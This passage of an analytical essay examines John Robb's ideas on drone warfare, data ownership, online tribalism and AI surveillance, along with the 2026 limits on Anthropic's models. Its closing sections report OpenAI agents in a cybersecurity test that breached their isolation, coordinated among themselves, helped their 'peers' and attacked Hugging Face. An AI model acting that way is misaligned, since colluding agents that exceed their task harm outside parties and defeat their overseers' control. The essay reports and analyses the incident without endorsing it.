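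The programme also developed over several years. In 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, an effort to field vast numbers of cheap drones to counter China. According to Defense One (2026), Replicator was struggling by 2025, and the Pentagon folded it into DAWG late that year. This was all before the Iran war, which Robb considers the trigger. The war may have increased the request, but it can't explain why the programme existed.

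Congress has been sympathetic to the aim and wary of the Pentagon's ability to carry it out:

- In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a new robot-warfare command under a four-star general into its defence policy bill, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.
- The House and Senate versions of that bill also reflect worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers it already has, according to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.
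- The Senate's appropriators recommended about $92 billion above the discretionary request for a list of priorities that includes drones and defences against them. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they warned that "one-time infusions of cash" would not be enough. A committee recommendation is not yet an appropriation.

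On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027. It still lacked the necessary legislation on 2 December. Vincent (2026) reported that day, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials planned to confer with Congress by the end of the month. The officials wrote that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

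Robb claims modest credit for the change, writing that his paper "seeded the conversations" that made it possible and that this was probably what the chairman had wanted from the paper. Nothing public supports the claim. In the free part of the post, he names no official who read the paper and later acted on it, and the budget came ten years after the paper. Hegseth gave a different reason for the change. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth told his audience Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt.

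Robb argues in the same post that only a failure too big to ignore has ever made a large bureaucracy change its orientation, and that the Iran war was such a failure. The paper is hardly necessary to this theory, though it could still have mattered by giving officials an idea to use once the failure came. Showing that it did would require the text, a later document that drew on it, or an official who remembers using it.

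### The Senate hearing of 2021

On 21 September 2021 the Senate's antitrust subcommittee held a hearing on whether big collections of personal data harm competition and consumers. Robb testified alongside witnesses from Facebook, Google, the advertising company Kinesso, and Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Big Data, Big Questions* (2024). Robb called himself "a bit of an outlier" because he was not a lawyer. Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat in the chair, introduced him as a pilot who had served "with the Special Forces". That name properly belongs to the Army's Green Berets, so her introduction doesn't establish what he did in the military.

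His written statement, *Making Big Data Work for Us* (2021), begins with the value of data for training AI. Robb argued that China lets the state manage data and gives up freedom for prosperity, while Europe restricts data collection through privacy law and gives up prosperity for social stability. The United States, in his view, had not chosen an approach, and in the meantime its companies behaved like feudal lords, who own the data and "farm" people for it. He wanted people to own their data because he believed land ownership had helped end feudalism.

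He filled in the details in written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record*. These are undated, but he mentions Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, so he wrote them at least eleven months after the hearing. Together with his testimony they describe a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. The law would make each person the owner of what they upload and of the tracking data that companies collect about them, such as clicks, page visits and location.
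2. That data would leave the platforms for a repository that the owner controls.
3. A broker with a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, would pool it with other people's. Robb's example was a pool for the people of North Carolina, with brokers competing to sign them up.
4. Companies, universities and open-source projects would license data from the pool to build AI, and the members would receive royalties or services.

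Robb wanted the pool to settle compensation for a whole population at once. People constantly upload pictures and text that someone else made, so it would be very hard to work out what each person is owed. He also expected brokers to earn enough to hire the lawyers and technologists needed to protect the data, which he thought more reliable than "overwhelmed bureaucrats" enforcing privacy rules.

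Robb also asked for a set of digital rights, because ownership would not stop a platform from throwing someone off. He told the senators that Americans are protected from overreach by the government but not by companies. The rights would define what people may not say online, when a platform may ban them, and when it may use a "soft ban", which lets someone publish posts but hides them from readers. Platforms would have to notify people quickly and resolve disputes. Without such rights, he foresaw "a long night of data-fueled oppression", an early version of a scenario he has since developed in his newsletter.

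Both proposals depend on knowing people's identities. Robb wanted a digital identity that connects accounts to the living person behind them, checked much as a bank checks a new customer. He meant it to exist alongside anonymity, not to replace it. But a register of the people behind the accounts could also help a government or company monitor and punish speech, and Robb did not explain who would keep it or how they would guard it.

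### What the senators asked

Only Klobuchar and Mike Lee of Utah, the senior Republican, questioned Robb. Most of the others spent their time on Facebook's leaked research into Instagram's effect on teenage girls.

Klobuchar noted that Facebook had earned $51.58 in advertising per user in the United States and Canada in the previous quarter, and asked whether it should pay that to its users. Robb replied that owners would "at least be able to compare offers" but would not get the full amount. At that rate, Facebook would earn about $206 per user a year before costs, so a royalty on advertising would have been small. Robb expected far more from AI, and in his written answers he put the possible value of ownership or royalty rights in big AI systems at tens of trillions of dollars, without explaining the estimate.

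When Klobuchar asked for the strongest argument for making companies pay, Robb said that ownership would change how people see their data. He said they would share more if they could set the terms, and many companies could use the data instead of only the one that collected it. Lee asked whether data brokers such as Acxiom, Kinesso's sister company, help people regain control of their data. Robb said they act "in opposition" to that by combining data from many sources, although they might one day manage the repositories. His later plan gives brokers a central role but makes them work for the people whose data they hold.

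The Senate Banking Committee had already held a hearing on data ownership in October 2019, published as *Data Ownership* (2021). Will Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a conservative policy group, argued against the idea at the hearing. According to *AAF’s Will Rinehart Testifies Before Senate on Data Ownership*, he said that privacy rights don't require property rights, and that personal data is hard to price because buyers want the insights they can draw from it, not the raw data. Robb's pools partly address the second point, since a broker could sell access to a collection large enough to yield insights, but they don't settle how to divide the money.

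### Is data a competition problem?

The witnesses from Facebook and Google denied that holding a lot of data protects a company from rivals, but Sheila Colclasure of Kinesso told the senators that market power belongs to whoever controls the data. Steve Satterfield of Facebook pointed out that AOL and MySpace had plenty of user data when Facebook overtook them. Markham Erickson of Google named Zoom, Snapchat, Spotify and Pinterest as companies that had succeeded without data from established firms. He added that data is non-rival, meaning one company's use of a fact about someone doesn't stop another from using it. Lee attacked both companies but accepted part of their case. He said that data is not a finite resource and that punishing a firm for gathering enough of it to work at scale "smacks of penalizing success".

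These are reasonable objections to treating size alone as an offence, but they are weaker when a company's data comes from people using its own dominant product. A new search engine can buy someone's age and address from a broker, but it can't buy the record of what billions of people typed into Google and which results they clicked. Robb made a related argument in his answers to Senator Chuck Grassley. He agreed that new data appears every day, but said the big companies control its flow, and he blamed that control for the roughly 30 percent that smartphone companies take from transactions. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

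Charlotte Slaiman of Public Knowledge agreed with Robb that the platforms had too much power, but attributed that power to a different source. Slaiman said users who dislike how Facebook treats data can't easily leave because friends, businesses and even schools are on it. Slaiman's main remedies were interoperability, which would let people on different platforms communicate; rules against platforms favouring their own products; and stricter limits on mergers.

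This exposes a gap in Robb's plan. Someone who owns their data but can't realistically leave Facebook will probably sign whatever licence Facebook offers. Brokers bargaining for millions of people might get better terms, much as a trade union does, but a broker that represented most of a state's residents would itself become a gatekeeper. Slaiman also called for a digital regulator. Robb would accept one that oversaw the new brokers, but told Senator Thom Tillis that one focused on privacy rules and content moderation would be "a disaster".

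### What became law

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of Robb's proposals. Nearly four years after he testified, another Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing, *Protecting the Virtual You* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). One witness, Joel Thayer, was still thanking senators for their commitment to "building out a privacy framework" (*Testimony of Joel Thayer*, 2025). In 2022 Congress did pass a bill that Klobuchar had promoted at the 2021 hearing, but it raised the fees companies pay when they notify regulators of large mergers and had nothing to do with Robb's ideas.

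The rights against platforms face a constitutional obstacle as well as a political one. In a 2024 case about Texas and Florida social media laws, the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to carry can be protected speech. The nearest equivalent to Robb's right of resolution is in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which since February 2024 has required online platforms to give reasons when they remove or hide a post, and most of them to let users appeal.

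## The subscription newsletter and its account of AI

Robb now publishes the Global Guerrillas Report, a paid newsletter on war, politics and technology. He began selling it on Patreon around 2017 and also sells it on Substack. In it he has extended his account of the Iraqi insurgency to protests, American elections and, increasingly, AI.

### What subscribers get

Robb promises "a book-scale idea in five easy-to-read pages", according to Newsletterly, a directory of newsletters. He also wants each framework to be as useful in ten years as it is today. These frameworks are much like the "pigeonholes" he made at Forrester. He published 16 Substack posts between mid-December 2025 and mid-July 2026, a little over two a month, though the directory describes a monthly report. In most posts, the opening is free and the conclusions are only for subscribers who pay $5 a month or $50 a year. In June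 2026 another directory, SideStack, listed more than 12,000 free subscribers and more than 100 paying ones, not counting Patreon. Robb also writes regularly for the Grey Swan Investment Fraternity, a group for private investors.

Between March and July 2026, much of the newsletter was about the Iran war. Robb has also written about weight-loss drugs, longevity research and welfare fraud.

One of Robb's military forecasts has held up fairly well. In an interview with The Great Simplification from about the end of 2023, he said he had thought up "zero-day war" while working for the Joint Chiefs. In such a war, an attacker would hide drones throughout an enemy's territory long in advance and activate them all on the first day. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia in trucks, and Robb declared that zero-day warfare had arrived. The hidden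 drones and the surprise matched his idea, but the drones had little of the autonomy he had imagined. Ukrainian operators steered them through Russia's mobile phone network, whereas Robb's machines would find their own electricity and choose among targets.

### From insurgents to voters

Robb says that networked organisations evolved from insurgency to protest and then to politics. In *The Pursuit of Chaos* (2025) he describes Donald Trump's 2016 campaign as an open-source insurgency, a term he had used for Iraq. Anyone could join and contribute, and people copied whatever worked. They needed to agree only on putting Trump in the White House. Robb thinks such movements fall apart when they reach their goal, and he says this one left Trump to govern alone.

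The comparison suits Trump's campaign better than it did Iraq in one way, because the campaign had a leader, as most open-source projects do. But Trump also had a paid staff and a party's place on the ballot, which hardly fits the idea of a war without a common command. Robb says that by 2024 a few hundred large accounts on X were acting as gatekeepers for the movement, and he accepts that it had become less decentralised.

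In February 2026 Robb wrote that activists in Minneapolis had tried to start a national movement against immigration enforcement by training volunteers and tracking federal agents through a shared database. He claimed they wanted to provoke an overreaction that would discredit the government. He also claimed the movement failed to spread as the 2020 protests had, even after agents shot dead Renee Good and Alex Pretti. He drew on Che Guevara's theory of the vanguard, a small, dedicated group that acts first so that others will follow. This theory is older than the idea of open-source warfare and gives organisers a much larger role.

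### Networked tribalism

Robb added the idea of networked tribalism to explain why these movements last and why they hate each other. He uses the term for leaderless online groups held together by a shared enemy and a shared way of fitting news into a pattern.

It starts with information overload. People online receive far more than they can read, so they scan it and pick out whatever fits a picture they already have. Robb told OODA Loop in 2021 that people can build such a picture alone or with millions of others. A shared picture saves a lot of effort because others have already worked out what each event means.

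In *Tribal Terrorism*, from April 2026, Robb warns that online tribes form around an enemy and that members read everything the enemy does as proof of evil. Older tribes instead told stories about where they came from and what they had survived together. Emotion strengthens the bond within online tribes. Robb told The Great Simplification that a video of someone suffering can make viewers feel related to the victim, a feeling he calls fictive kinship. Viewers' friends reinforce the feeling, and the viewers gradually stop noticing harm done by their own side.

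The larger framework comes from David Ronfeldt, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Ronfeldt argued in 1996 that societies have developed four ways of organising themselves: tribes, hierarchical institutions, markets and networks. Each new form changes the older ones without replacing them. Robb has credited Ronfeldt in interviews. In *The Pursuit of Chaos* he turns the four forms into kinds of decision-making and treats nationalism as the tribal kind on a national scale. Ronfeldt expected networks to strengthen civil society most, but Robb thinks they have so far revived a crude form of tribe. Ronfeldt also allowed for this, because he believed people return to tribes when other forms fail them.

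Experiments give the mechanism some support. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied more than 23,000 users around the 2020 American election. For three months they cut what some of these users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on how extreme the users' views were or how they felt about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested something closer to Robb's idea by moving hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer such posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder.

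Together, the two studies suggest that hostile content matters more than hearing mainly from one's own side, which favours Robb's emphasis on the enemy. But two points is a small change, and a ten-day experiment can't show where the hostility came from. Robb says networked tribalism emerged during the 2016 campaign, but Americans' dislike of the opposing party had been growing since the 1980s.

His examples are also one-sided. *Tribal Terrorism* lists the murder of Trump's ally Charlie Kirk and four attacks or attempted attacks aimed at Trump, and Robb claims that every attacker's manifesto is full of tribal pattern-matching. Investigators found no manifesto from Thomas Crooks, who shot Trump in July 2024. Robb leaves out the murder of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, and her husband in June 2025. If he is right about the mechanism, it should produce violence on both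 sides, so the Hortman case might have supported his argument.

On The Great Simplification, Robb suggested that platforms install "circuit breakers" to slow the spread of calls for war or violence in the first weeks after a shocking event. This would require someone to decide which posts to slow down, and his later writing is largely about the danger of giving anyone that power.

### The hollow state

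In *Hollow State End Game* (June 2026), Robb applies the theory to governments. He says most countries are now hollow states, which keep their laws and offices but have lost the shared national loyalty that made them work. Online tribes compete to replace that loyalty. Distrust grows until the government can no longer make coherent decisions, and it finally turns to surveillance and censorship to stay in control. In March he had used the term more loosely, for states that were illegitimate, corrupt and unable to deliver prosperity.

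Britain is his main example. He claims that assaults by immigrants soared, that the government suppressed news of them instead of preventing more, and that people who wanted a return to nationalism then took up the story online. The free part of the post gives no figures for the assaults. Robb had written the previous December that Britain arrests 30 people a day for "offensive speech". The number is about right, since police made roughly 12,000 arrests under the relevant laws in 2023, but those laws also cover threats and harassment.

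China is a problem for the theory. Robb calls it an exception, a country that isn't hollow, but he also told OODA Loop that the system of control he fears is very similar to China's. A state can evidently build such a system without first losing its national loyalty.

### The Long Night

Robb calls this system the Long Night, a scenario in which AI and online networks enforce a single permitted way of thinking. He dates the idea to 2017. In *The Long Night Returns* (2025) he describes how AI would bring it about in three stages:

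1. AI censors. It analyses every conversation and image on every platform, and before long does so in real time for a whole population.
2. The authorities align the AI itself. Developers train it to discourage or block conversations that depart from the orthodoxy. Robb says about a billion people already use AI as friends, therapists, advisers or tutors, so a child's tutor could shape the child's character.
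3. AI profiles individuals. A "minder" follows each person, predicts their behaviour and gives them scores. People who deviate may lose access to jobs or public services, or hear from the police.

He compares this with East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers to watch some 16 million people. AI could do most of that work. This claim is the most convincing part of the scenario, because the cost of labour has always limited surveillance, whichever party or ideology was behind it.

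The political forecast is weaker. Robb expects the "blue network", his name for the online opposition to Trump, to win power in 2028 and then use regulators against Elon Musk's companies until Musk gives up control of X. He says the Long Night is already advancing in Europe, and cites the European Union's $140 million fine on X in December 2025. He thinks the EU wanted to force X to open its data so it could prove further violations. The three grounds for the fine were researchers' access to data, misleading verification badges and a poor archive of advertisements, none of which concerned what users may say.

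The Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. This is the clearest recent case in the United States of a government punishing an AI company over its principles. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting illegal on 27 August 2026, according to court documents summarised by MINT Research (2026). Robb has good reason to fear that governments will press AI companies to help with surveillance, but the case doesn't fit his account of who would apply the pressure.

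### Open models and private agents

Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act on intended values, and they worry a great deal about systems that pursue unintended goals. Robb mostly asks whose values AI systems will have. He said on The Great Simplification that the current fight is "over who gets to insert their values into these AIs". When Nate Hagens asked whether a parent could order a tutor that taught only science and had no opinions, Robb said he didn't think that would be possible. He would rather have many AIs with different values, including open-source ones that families can inspect and change.

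The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a good test of Robb's claim about open models when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone could download R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. R1 avoided subjects that Beijing censors, such as the Tiananmen killings of 1989, but within weeks the American company Perplexity published a retrained copy that discussed them. Inspecting a model is harder than changing it, because nobody can read billions of weights as a programmer reads code. Robb therefore went too far in saying that users of an open model will "know what it's doing".

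He was talking about Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, which has published the weights of some older versions. But most users rely on the version the company runs, and in July 2025 users found that Grok was looking up Musk's opinions before answering some contentious questions. Robb admitted in the same interview that it was "nerve wracking" to have so much depend on Musk.

His other alternative is for people to own the AI that does their work. In *The AI Middle*, from February 2026, Robb describes the man who repairs his pellet stove. The repairman has loaded his annotated manuals into an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent searches repair forums and looks for parts on eBay and from suppliers, so he can diagnose a fault and quote a price quickly. Robb expects agents like this to become valuable property, because each holds knowledge that only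 its builder has. He hopes they will support a new middle class, as home ownership supported the old one.

The repairman owns his notes, but he probably rents the model that uses them from a company that can raise its price or withdraw it. An open model would remove that risk, but his advantage will still shrink as competitors build their own agents, and customers will then get much of the benefit through lower prices.

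Robb was much gloomier three months later. In *The Fall of the Republic* he predicts a "grim hellscape" if a few wealthy people own billions of AI workers, and he compares this future with Rome after its second war with Carthage, which ended in 201 BC. Conquest brought rich Romans huge numbers of slaves, who worked their great estates in place of the citizen farmers who had supplied the army. Rome later recruited landless men, who were more loyal to their generals than to the Republic, and the generals fought civil wars.

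Robb relies on Appian and Plutarch, who wrote more than two centuries after these events. Modern historians have questioned their account. Nathan Rosenstein argues in *Rome at War* (2004) that small farms survived alongside the estates and that the free population was growing. The comparison also depends on what is scarce. Unlike a Roman farm, an open model can be copied almost for free, but running billions of agents takes chips and electricity, and a small number of companies control most of the chips.

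### The limits on Anthropic's models

Access became a practical question in June 2026. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. The government decided that the models' ability to find and exploit security flaws was a national security risk and barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

Robb objected on 30 June in *Locking Down Autonomy*. He accepted that the models had become far more capable and said the best could do about 16 hours of work unsupervised. But he called the warnings from AI companies' chief executives self-serving, because frightening the government would lead it to restrict their competitors, especially open-source ones. He argued that the limits had less to do with security than with keeping the benefits of AI for "incumbent elites". He thought skilled users were becoming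 national assets and that an early lead for Americans would widen as they learned.

By then, Robb noted, about 100 government-vetted companies and organisations could use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating over Fable 5. Both models later returned to use. The episode does not fit Robb's charge neatly, because the company that shut off its own products was itself an incumbent. But large companies can afford to negotiate with Washington, so a system in which the government vets customers and bargains over access would probably suit them better than small ones.

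Within weeks, there was evidence that the danger was real. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They stole data over several days, Tuquero (2026) reported in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that researchers from two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack.

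The company chiefs' warnings were right about the risk, though the chiefs may well have had selfish reasons for giving them. People with less to gain were also alarmed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who called the incident "far more severe than I expected" and noted that agents often tried to help their "peers" even when this did nothing for their own task. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and is hardly neutral, but he was reporting Cotra's judgement. He later reported that about 1,337 AI company employees had asked the government to help pace AI progress, which could cost them money if it slowed their employers down.

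The attack also supported Robb's view in two ways. Limits on who may use a released model would not have prevented it, because the agents were running inside the company that made them. The attack also showed that a defender can't always wait for a supplier's permission. Safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face's defence, so it turned to a Chinese open-source model, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

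Robb's earlier work contains a good argument against him. *Brave New War* warned that cheap technology would let one person do as much damage as an army, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. In *Locking Down Autonomy*, he mentions that the government wants to keep these tools from "rogue actors", but he spends much more of the post on the motives behind the limits than on other ways to stop such people.

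Robb also says little about AI escaping control, since he worries mainly about who will control it. In the same post, he describes a person who supplies the orientation, in Boyd's sense, while the AI does the task and then waits for corrections. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents agreed on an aim nobody had given them and copied one another's methods without a commander. That looks more like the insurgency Robb described in Iraq than the obedient workforce in his writing about AI.
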